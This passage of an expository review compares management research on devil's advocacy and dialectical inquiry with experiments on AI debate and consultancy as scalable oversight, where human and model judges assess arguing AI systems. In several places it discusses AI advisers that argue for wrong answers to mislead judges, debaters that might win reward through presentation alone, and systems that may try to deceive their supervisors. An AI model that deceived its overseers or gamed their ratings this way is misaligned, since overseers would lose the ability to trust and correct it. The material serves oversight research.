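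The order of the reports could also distort a comparison. In the example of the invented company, suppose a reader gives two-thirds of the weight to whichever report comes last. The reader will predict 8 if the expert's report (12) comes before the counter-plan (6), and 10 if it comes after. If the true ratio is 6, the error in the second case is twice the error in the first. An experimenter who always presented the counter-plan last would therefore make dialectical inquiry look more accurate when the counter-plan was right and less accurate when the expert was right.

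Experimenters usually control for order effects by giving half of the participants each order and averaging the results. This works for a plan and a counter-plan, because either can come first. It works less well for a critique, which makes little sense before the report it criticises. The critic therefore has the last word in most experiments, and some of the advantage of devil's advocacy could come from that position instead of from the criticism. The order of speakers raises the same problem in AI debates. Schweiger and Finger's objection weakens the ranking of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry more than it weakens the case for opposition, but it affects both.

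### Combining the results

By the late 1980s the experiments had produced conflicting results, and most were small. Schwenk and Cosier, for example, had 96 students, or 32 for each kind of advice if they divided them evenly. If one kind of advice really improved predictions over another by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but useful amount, a conventional significance test would detect the difference in only a little over one in five experiments of that size. A reviewer who counted significant results would find few and might conclude that the methods were equally good.

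Meta-analysis avoids this by putting all the results on one scale. For each study, the analyst divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation. The analyst then averages these effect sizes across studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) applied this method to the dispute and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. Schwenk found that neither technique was superior, which persuaded Simko to leave devil's advocacy out of the experiments that followed and work on improving dialectical inquiry.

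Schwenk's second meta-analysis, published in 1990, also compared both techniques with the expert approach. Devil's advocacy was better than the expert approach in general. Dialectical inquiry was not demonstrably better than the expert approach on ill-structured tasks, and neither technique beat the other. These findings are compatible. For example, if devil's advocacy improved on the expert approach by 0.4 standard deviations and dialectical inquiry by 0.2, with a margin of error of 0.3 on every comparison, only the difference between devil's advocacy and the expert approach would be significant. The findings suggest that dialectical inquiry may lie between the other two, though they would also fit it having no effect.

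The result on ill-structured tasks counts against Mason and Mitroff's recommendation of dialectical inquiry for such problems. But the evidence is older and narrower than readers may expect from a meta-analysis, and averaging cannot remove a flaw that many of the studies share, such as a fixed order of presentation or a counter-plan without a critique.

### Predictions for AI debate

The participants in these experiments could see the cues for themselves, so the findings apply most directly to debates in which the judge can examine the evidence. If tests show that the findings don't hold in those debates, there is little reason to expect them to hold in others.

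The scoring also differs, because a numerical prediction can improve by degrees, while a choice between two answers is either right or wrong. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in the mutiny, which is the wrong answer, and a critic reduces this to 60%. The judge still chooses the mutiny, so the critic has had no effect on accuracy as most AI debate experiments measure it. Yet the squared error of the judge's probability has fallen from 0.81 to 0.36. Experimenters should therefore record the judge's probabilities as well as the verdicts, or they may miss improvements that the older experiments could measure.

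With those conditions, the reading experiments support the following predictions:

1. When half of the proposed answers are wrong, judges who read an answer and a critique of it will be more accurate than judges who read only the case for the answer. The prediction fails if a sufficiently large experiment finds no gain, in probabilities or in verdicts.

2. Two debaters who each present a case, and never respond to each other, will help the judge no more than a single critic does. A clear advantage for the two unanswered cases would refute this.

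3. Allowing those debaters to attack each other's cases will raise accuracy to roughly the level that a single critic achieves. This follows from Schwenk's combined condition, and it fails if the attacks add nothing or if full debate is clearly better than the critic.

4. When both answers are wrong and the judge may reject both, judges will do so more often after reading critiques than after reading two opposed cases. This is the least certain of the predictions, because it depends on Schwenk and Cosier's explanation and not only on their results.

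5. Judges will rate opposing arguments as more helpful than agreeing ones even in experiments where their accuracy does not improve. The prediction fails if their ratings rise only when their accuracy does.

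## Decision quality in groups that argue

Experimenters could check every price/earnings prediction against a true figure, but nobody can check the decision to build a second plant that way. The company sees only the result of the option it chose, and a sensible choice can still end badly if a recession follows. Researchers who studied groups making such decisions therefore had experts rate the finished recommendations. Decision quality is that rating, whereas accuracy is how often, or how closely, an answer matches one known to be correct.

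Researchers do not always distinguish decision quality from accuracy. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues wrote of decision quality, but they were measuring accuracy, because their 135 groups of three chose among four options in a hiring case and only one option was correct.

Developers want to use AI debate on questions that have no answer key, such as whether a long research plan is sound, but experiments on debate use questions that have one. Management researchers studied open-ended questions and had no key to check the results against. Their raters, much like the judge of an AI debate, read what other people had written and could not look up the answer, so a persuasive but mistaken plan could have fooled them too.

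### The experiment of 1986

The best-known comparison is *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (1986), by Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan. Simko reports that the participants were MBA students who worked in groups on a business case. Chanin and Simko later repeated the design with a business game and groups of four.

Each group used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Drawing on the 1986 study, Tung and Quaddus (2001) describe a typical devil's advocacy session in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*. Half of the group develops assumptions and a strategy without the other half. The critics then look for faults, the planners revise their work to address the valid criticisms, and the exchange continues until both halves accept the result.

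A panel of management educators and researchers rated each group's recommendations and, separately, the assumptions behind them. If the managers in the plant example decide to lease a small site because demand is growing in one region, the lease is the recommendation and the regional growth is an assumption. Group members also answered a questionnaire about their experience.

The panel rated both the assumptions and the recommendations from the two forms of opposition higher than those from consensus. It also rated assumptions from dialectical inquiry higher than those from devil's advocacy, as one might expect, since dialectical inquiry makes people write down two opposed sets of assumptions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan did not claim the same advantage for its recommendations. Recommendations are the more relevant measure for AI debate, because a judge has to reach the right verdict, not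 produce a good list of assumptions.

People in consensus groups, however, were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together, and readier to accept their group's decision. Simko saw a dilemma in this, because a procedure that improves a group's plan may also leave its members reluctant to plan together again.

Schweiger and Sandberg later used the same design to compare each group with its best member as well as its average one. Under both conflict procedures, the group's recommendations were significantly better than its best member's, and in dialectical groups the assumptions were too. Consensus groups showed no significant gain. A group can match its best member by identifying and deferring to that person, but to do better it has to correct that person's mistakes or combine several people's ideas. The groups that argued therefore seem to have produced something that none of their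 members had at the start.

### Managers, and the effect of practice

MBA students are used to arguing about cases in class, so the result might not have held for people with planning jobs. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning. They also followed the managers over time to see what effect experience with each procedure had.

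Groups that used either form of opposition again made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Their members reported that they re-evaluated their own assumptions and recommendations more, but accepted their group's decision less. These two reactions may be connected, since people who have just found weak points in their own thinking have reason to suspect that the group's thinking has some too.

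This time the two conflict procedures did not differ. Tung and Quaddus summarise three further experiments, from 1992 to 1995, in which groups worked through computer software, and none found a significant difference between the two procedures. Dialectical inquiry's lead on assumptions in 1986 is therefore a weak reason to prefer two AI debaters to one critic. The advantage over consensus was more consistent, though it appeared on different measures. In one of the three experiments, the conflict groups made better recommendations than the consensus groups but their assumptions were no better. In the other two, their assumptions were more valid, though in one of these only with dialectical inquiry.

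As the managers gained experience, they made better decisions, re-evaluated more, reacted more favourably and took less time. Judges of AI debates may also improve over their first few sessions. If they do, an experiment that tests each judge once would underestimate them. But experience also helped the consensus groups, so some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the exercise or with colleagues. The 1989 results therefore give no reason to expect judges of debates to improve more than judges who question a consultant.

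### More options to choose from

Valacich and Schwenk compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and the expert approach in groups that met face to face or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate developed and considered more solutions to a case problem and chose better recommendations than the other groups. In Schweiger's earlier experiments, dialectical inquiry did at least as well as devil's advocacy.

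The larger number of alternatives may explain the better choice. If the quality of options follows a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical option, and the best of five is 1.16 better. A group only benefits from this if it can recognise the best option on its list. A longer list is not always enough. The computer-mediated groups also considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree, and Valacich and Schwenk do not report that they made better recommendations. They liked the process more than face-to-face groups did, but not the outcome.

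In the usual AI debate experiment, the judge must pick one of two fixed answers. If the advantage of devil's advocacy came from extra alternatives, it should disappear in that experiment and return when the judge may propose an answer that neither side has defended.

### What the raters may have rewarded

Groups that argue have heard the main objections to their plan by the time they write it up, so they can answer them in the text. A panel might rate such a plan highly because it looks well argued, even if it would be no wiser to follow than another group's plan. Dialectical groups also have to end their debate with an agreed list of assumptions, so they practice producing one of the two things that Schweiger's panel scored.

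Agreement among the raters would not rule this out. Suppose that each rating is the sum of three parts,

rating = quality + polish + error,

where quality is how good the plan really is, polish is how well argued it looks, and error is peculiar to the individual rater. Let the parts be independent of each other, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The scores of two raters then have a correlation of (1 + 1)/2.5 = 0.8, which would normally count as good agreement, but each rater's scores have a correlation of only 1/√2.5, or about 0.63, with real quality. Raters who ignored quality altogether and responded only to polish would still agree with each other at 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

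Simko raised the related objection that a panel reading case recommendations can at best predict how well a strategy would work. Simko therefore had undergraduates, MBA students and managers run simulated firms, and compared the firms on measures that included return on investment and cost per unit. Dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus. The simulation's profit calculations don't depend on how well a plan is written, so this result counts against the suspicion that Schweiger's panel had rewarded polish alone. It doesn't prove that the plans would succeed in a real market, because the simulated firms' results depend on rules written by the game's designer.

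Chanin and Simko's experiment gives weaker support. They had 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers play a business game using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus or, as a control, none of these. The dialectical groups budgeted significantly more for plant and for research and development than any of the others. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of better long-term planning, but they measured spending, not earnings. Judged by spending, managers who build the second plant would outscore managers who lease a small site, even if the competitor is about to reopen. Participants in the experiment were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy than with consensus, contrary to the 1986 result.

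Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a hiring task that measured whether groups chose the correct candidate, not how well they argued. The task was a hidden profile, in which members have to pool information that each of them alone holds. Groups rarely found the correct candidate when all their members began with the same wrong preference, and they did better when members disagreed at the start. However, members disagreed because their own preferences differed, not because anyone had assigned them to opposite sides.

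The groups that argued probably did produce better plans, but the evidence does not show how much of the difference in ratings was due to better plans and how much to better presentation. AI debate would face the same uncertainty if developers used human ratings to confirm that it works on open-ended questions. They would be relying on the kind of judgment they were trying to test, and a debater trained on such ratings could earn a reward by improving either the plan or the presentation.

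### Opposition, structure and time

Besides arguing, the groups in the conflict conditions split into subgroups, wrote down their assumptions and followed a fixed series of steps. Any of these might have improved their plans. Fjermestad notes that groups who seek consensus without a set procedure often do worse than groups who follow one, because some members say too little and the group chooses before it has explored or criticised the alternatives. Procedures with no built-in opposition also reduce these problems. Fjermestad's examples include brainstorming and the nominal group technique, in which members write down ideas alone before the group discusses and ranks them.

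Schweiger's consensus groups had some structure if they worked under the rules that Simko later gave to similar groups. Those rules covered only how members should treat disagreement, and did not divide the work or require anyone to prepare a case.

Arguing can also take longer. In *Group strategic decision making*, Fjermestad, Czech and colleagues compared dialectical inquiry with a procedure called constructive consensus, in groups whose members exchanged messages by computer and did not have to be online at the same time. The dialectical groups needed significantly more time, and their decisions were no more effective. Evidently, neither extra time nor opposition was enough to produce better decisions than those of groups with a procedure of their own. The managers in the 1989 experiment made better decisions as they became quicker, so their improvement did not come from longer meetings.

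*A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* (Robertson, 2002) tested both conflict procedures against unstructured consensus and found no significant difference in decision quality. But it used only 12 groups of six students, four groups for each procedure. A comparison of two procedures at that size would miss a true difference of one standard deviation nearly four times in five, so the result hardly weakens Schweiger's evidence for an advantage over free discussion.

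Schweiger and Sandberg called for research on which parts of the debate matter, and suggested critical questioning and the organised presentation of conflicting ideas as candidates. A cooperative control group could help test this. Its members would split in two, write down their assumptions, present their plans to each other and take as long as a dialectical group, but the two halves would try to combine their plans instead of attacking them. If these groups were rated as highly as groups that argued, the benefit would come from structure and time, while lower ratings would mean that the attacks contributed something.

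### What a judge could gain without arguing

The result would apply most directly to AI debate if groups improved because of the content of the objections. A judge also reads objections and can drop a false assumption once someone exposes it. If groups improved because the arguments were structured, the judge could benefit too, since a case is easier to assess when its conclusion and assumptions are set out in order. But then a single AI required to lay out its answer the same way should help just as much, without an opponent.

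The judge would not get any benefit that comes from building and defending a plan. Dialectical inquiry may depend on that work, since it did well in Schweiger's groups but poorly among the United Way planners, who only read. Devil's advocacy has done well with both readers and groups, so it is more likely than dialectical inquiry to help a judge.

The effect of conflict may also depend on the kind of task. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 experiment by Murrell and colleagues in which high-conflict procedures, such as devil's advocacy, improved decisions on disjunctive tasks, where a group succeeds if one member has the answer and the others adopt it. The same procedures worsened results on additive tasks, where the result is the sum of everyone's contributions, and had no effect on conjunctive tasks, where the group can do only as well as its weakest member. Judging an AI debate is closest to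 a disjunctive task, because one debater with the right answer is enough if the judge recognises it.

An experiment with readers could settle much of this. Researchers would record groups arguing about a question with a known answer, then give the transcripts to people who had not taken part. Other people would read only the group's starting plan. If the transcript readers became as accurate as the groups, judges of AI debate could expect a similar benefit from reading. If only the groups improved, developers would have more reason to give the judge an active part, such as writing down an answer and defending it against questions from both debaters.

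## How accurately people and models judge AI debates

In the management experiments on prediction, people who read a plan and a critique of it generally made more accurate predictions than people who read only the plan. If the same holds for AI, a judge who hears two AI systems argue opposite sides should be right more often than a judge who hears only one system. Most AI experiments since 2023 have found this. In nearly all of them, however, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made it easy for debate to do better.

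### Early results

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers to hard questions about long stories, with one turn each in one experiment and two in another. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of questions and found that debate did help. The debaters could read the story, which was hidden from the judges. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning one consultant, but the debaters had to be skilled people. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate was ineffective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

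Language models soon argued well enough to serve as debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested them in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hiding the text from the judge. Human judges made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes such results to the evidence that debaters reveal from the hidden passage.

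Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial handicap, though. A more capable system will probably differ from its supervisor in reasoning and general knowledge as well as in what it has read. Kenton and colleagues therefore used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These six included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of equal or lower ability judged.

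Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat direct answering only when the judge could not see the article, and even then, a judge who read the article did better than one who relied on the debate. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage over direct answering or none.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use these systems. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. Judges believed it about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and the other argues against it. Compared with open consultancy, judges were slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones, so open debate is better when the model is often wrong but worse when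 it rarely is.

### Contested claims about health and climate

Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues began with no strong opinion about the answer. People who supervise AI on medical or political questions will often have one, which makes them prone to the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people who already had opinions about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. They judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge first marked a claim true or false, then spent three rounds either with two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or with one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side.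 In both cases the judge could ask questions and the AI systems could cite reference sources. The judge then judged the claim again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The two conditions started less than two points apart, so the comparison is fair, and the final ten-point difference was significant. However, the 896 sessions came from only 68 people, who each judged several claims.

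Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream beliefs, who improved from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to about 56% with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved under both procedures, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and the difference between 69.0% and 64.3% could easily be chance. In the final version of the study, which also included human judgments of claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues put debate's lead across the two subjects at 4 to 10%.

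### Unfamiliar claims about science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each participant only one session, so that nothing people learned in one debate could affect the next. They chose scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules. In the debate on supersonic aircraft, one debater correctly argued that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other argued that the country had only paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

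The judges knew less about the subject than the debaters did, but the experimenters hid no document from them. The experimenters told them not to look anything up. Judges in the consultancy condition could question the consultant, while those in the debate condition only read the exchange.

The 92 people who read a debate improved significantly, from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. The 80 who questioned a consultant showed no real change, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

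The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which complicates the comparison. The debate group gained 16.3 points and the consultancy group lost 2.5, a difference of 18.8 points, but more than half of that difference comes from the starting gap. The debate group finished only 8.9 points ahead. A gap of that size between groups of 92 and 80 would arise by chance about one time in four.

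A low start also leaves more room to improve. On a question with two possible answers, a group at 41% would rise to about 50% if everyone switched to guessing at random. If all 92 people had guessed this way, they would have reached 57.6% or better about one time in eleven.

The individual changes of mind show that the debate readers were not guessing. Of the 38 who were right before the debate, 4 switched to the wrong answer, whereas about 19 would have switched if they had been guessing. Of the 54 who were wrong, 19 switched to the right answer. In consultancy, 18 of the 41 who began right and 16 of the 39 who began wrong switched answers, which is close to what guessing would produce.

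The figures that Rahman and colleagues give for mainstream judges allow the same calculation:

| Judges and procedure | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

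In both experiments, debate corrected about as many wrong answers as consultancy did, or slightly fewer, but it changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. This fits the idea from the management research that opposition makes people less easily swayed by confident advice. When a persuasive consultant argues for the wrong answer, a judge who started with the right one hears nobody defend it, whereas in a debate the opposing debater does.

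If the debate group in Carro and colleagues' experiment had started at 51.25% accuracy, like the consultancy group, and had changed their minds at the rates in the table, 63% would have ended up right. The uneven start therefore probably exaggerates debate's gain and understates its final lead. The 63% estimate can be compared with results from people the team recruited for group discussions, who first read a debate and answered alone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one set of these answers, but only from 50.5% to 54.3% in another, and neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests.

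Accuracy rose most among people who held a false general belief about the subject, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. It went from 20.0% to 44.4%, so more than half were still wrong after the debate. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, though Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions.

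### When judges already trust the model

Supervisors often know a system's answer and have good reason to expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated this situation with 192 people, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a language model that they knew was right most of the time. It had answered three in four of these questions correctly when the experimenters asked it directly. Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both answers, in effect a debate with one turn on each side.

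The model alone scored 75%. People who had not read the opposed arguments scored 69%, so they would have done better by accepting the model's first answer. People who had read them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Overall, the arguments made no significant difference to people's accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they helped on the questions the model had got wrong.

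This is roughly what one would expect from a procedure that creates doubt. People who read the opposed arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and because three in four of the model's answers were correct, most of the answers they could doubt were right. Their probability estimates were no better either, with an average squared error of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people who had not read both arguments.

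In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions of this kind and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

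That is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An opposing debater would at least have shown these people something that contradicted the model. Recchia and colleagues accept that their null results concern simple procedures and are a poor guide to debates with several turns. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Recchia, study debate itself in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

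### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave language models the debates that their human judges had read. The models had much more knowledge of the subjects than the people did, and most were right more than 80% of the time before reading the debates.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
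| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with a consultant. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% when it answered directly to 76.6%, so it was more accurate without hearing any argument.

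Part of the explanation is that debate, like a critic who attacks every answer, does more harm when most answers are already right. The people in this experiment corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up 10.5% of their right ones. At those rates, debate helps only a judge who starts below about 77% accuracy, and a judge who started at 85% would fall to about 81%. GPT-5.2 started at 85% and improved, so it must have corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than people did, or given up a smaller share of its right ones.

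A high starting accuracy cannot explain all of these results, because Gemma started lowest and lost the most. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small models too weak to assess their arguments. But the gap in ability was presumably largest for the human judges, who did benefit. Kenton and colleagues suggest instead that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train and select them for answering questions directly. If so, training models to judge debates should help.

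The experimenters also tried to lower the models' initial accuracy by instructing each model to hold a general belief about the subject that was right in half of the cases and wrong in the rest. Initial accuracy fell to between 50% and 54% for the five larger models. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but barely changed that of the other three.

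Models with the wrong belief mostly kept it. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 20% of these cases, up from 4%, and GPT-5.2 in 6%, down from 17%. These figures are hard to interpret because the models were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may only have been following the first instruction.

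A model can gain less from debate than a person does and still be the more accurate judge. Rahman and colleagues found that after GPT-4o's debates about COVID-19, human judges were right 70.1% of the time and ordinary model judges 69.8%. Model judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Several of the models in the table were more accurate without a debate than people were after one. But their advantage came from information they already had, and it would disappear on questions that no existing model can answer.

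### What debate has to beat

The random consultant stands in for what Kenton and colleagues call a worst case of training on human ratings, and it gives experimenters equal numbers of right and wrong advisers to study. A commenter on the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge* accepted that open consultancy is in some ways more realistic, but argued that oversight research has to test the adversarial case. A system's usual accuracy doesn't protect its supervisor if the system might be trying to deceive them.

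A sincere adviser, like the planning staff under the expert approach, would still be harder to beat, and the results from Rahman and colleagues show how much difference this could make. Their breakdown implies that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a consultant who argued for the truth, and in 37% of sessions with one who argued against it. If the consultant is right in a fraction c of cases, the judge's accuracy is therefore about

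0.84c + 0.37(1 − c).

With c at one half, this gives the 60% that they reported. The figure passes debate's 70.1% once c is above about 0.7, and reaches 79% with a consultant who is right nine times in ten. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would raise the figure further. A consultant that chose its own side and was right on three questions in four, like the model that Recchia and colleagues used, would therefore be more useful than the debates in this experiment.

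The calculation assumes that judges respond to a sincere consultant as they did to a randomly assigned one, so it can't replace an experiment. Open consultancy is the closest comparison to the expert approach, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any scalable oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

Random consultancy also becomes a weaker baseline as models improve. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, as Recchia and colleagues summarise them, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Half of those consultants were defending a wrong answer, so the judges became less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow even if judges of debates become no more accurate. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object more broadly that existing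 debate experiments do not generalise to other methods of oversight. They propose comparing methods by how strongly each one rewards an AI for telling the truth instead of deceiving.

Using direct answering as the baseline avoids the problem of the bad adviser. This baseline is easy to beat when the judge knows nothing, as with a hidden story, but hard to beat when the judge already knows most of the answers. Kenton and colleagues said that strong evidence for debate would be a large advantage over direct answering, or a result as good as letting the judge read the article, but they found neither.

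The choice of score can mislead in the same way as the choice of baseline. The forum discussion gives an example of two judges who guess at random. One calls half of all answers correct and scores 0.5 on the measure, while the other calls 90% correct and scores 0.18. These values match the harmonic mean of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. If consultants make judges credulous and debates make them suspicious, debate will score higher on such a measure even when judges can't tell right answers from wrong ones in either setting.

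### Where the older finding holds

The prediction holds best for people who know little about the subject and whose only alternative is an adviser as likely to be wrong as right. Under those conditions, people judged questions about hidden stories and claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy, and the smaller experiment on unfamiliar science suggests the same. People were also more accurate after a debate than they had been alone. It is not known whether debate would help people who have a sincere and usually correct adviser, and the figures from Rahman and colleagues suggest that it might not.

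For model judges, the finding holds when the debaters have read something the judge has not. When the judge saw the same material, debate had no reliable advantage over direct answering. It still beat random consultancy in all of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, but not for Claude Sonnet 4 in the later experiment.

How often a judge would be wrong alone is a better guide to whether opposition will help than how much of the evidence the judge can see. Debate between AI systems has helped least when judges can see all the evidence, which seems to reverse what the price/earnings experiments would predict, since their participants could see all the cues. But those participants did not know how the cues determined the ratio, and had no way to work it out before they made their first predictions. A capable model that sees a mathematics problem can often solve it without help. The participants were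 more like people reading about supersonic aircraft, who had the whole question in front of them and still did not know the answer.

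## One critic or two advocates, assigned or sincere

A company that wants a plan challenged can appoint one critic or commission a rival plan. It can pick someone who already disagrees with the plan or ask a supporter to argue against it. It also has to decide who speaks last. People who design AI debates face the same choices, and the older experiments bear on all of them.

### A critique or a rival case

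The management experiments never showed that a full counter-plan reliably beats a critique. Schwenk's meta-analyses found no overall difference, and individual experiments conflicted. In Schweiger's 1986 experiment, a panel rated the assumptions of dialectical groups higher than those of devil's advocate groups. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro tested only 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found the opposite, although the devil's advocate groups took longer over their plans.

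*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closest to testing the same choice with AI. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The researchers used 976 programming problems, where a correct program must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from examples and must fill in a grid exactly. They compared debate with open consultancy, which doesn't use the randomly assigned adviser that made debate look good in earlier experiments.

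The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B on code, by 14.0 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro on puzzles, and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 on puzzles. It made no detectable difference in two other pairings on code (+1.4 and −0.2 points).

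The researchers also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first message. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. The following table gives the percentage of solutions each participant misjudged.

| Debater and judge | Critic | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, critic's first message | Judge, full debate |
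|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 10.7 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 9.1 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 21.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 20.3 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 23.7 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 |

In the first three rows, one message from the critic brought the judge's error rate down to about the critic's own. The main improvement over consultancy was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. This helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones would, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

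Adding a second adviser who was not a critic did not have this effect. In a preliminary test on code, the researchers added another consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution without seeing the first. The judge's score rose from 0.695 to 0.717 in the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 in the smaller one. The two independent solutions resemble the opposed reports in the price/earnings experiments, although the consultants could also reach the same answer. In both settings, readers seem to have gained more from a critique of the proposal than from a second proposal.

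The benefit again depended heavily on how badly the judge did alone. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as strong as the debaters, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions reduced the lead to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate for that pairing. With both changes, the remaining 1.9 points were not significant. Scores after debate barely moved in any of these reruns; the lead shrank because the judges became better at assessing a solution without a critic.

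### What the critic has to know

A critic does not always help when checking is easier than solving. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, yet debate had no effect in two of them. Those two pairings lacked both of the conditions already described: a critic who classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, and a judge who checks the critic's reasons.

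An example shows how these conditions work. Suppose that a judge alone misjudges 22 solutions in 100 and a critic misjudges 11, roughly as in the first row of the table, and that they share 6 of these mistakes. Only the critic is right on 16 solutions, and only the judge is right on 5. A judge who always adopts the critic's verdict ends with 11 mistakes. A judge who checks the critic's reasons might adopt the verdict in 14 of the 16 cases where only the critic is right and in 1 of the 5 where only the judge is right, and would end with 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 mistakes.

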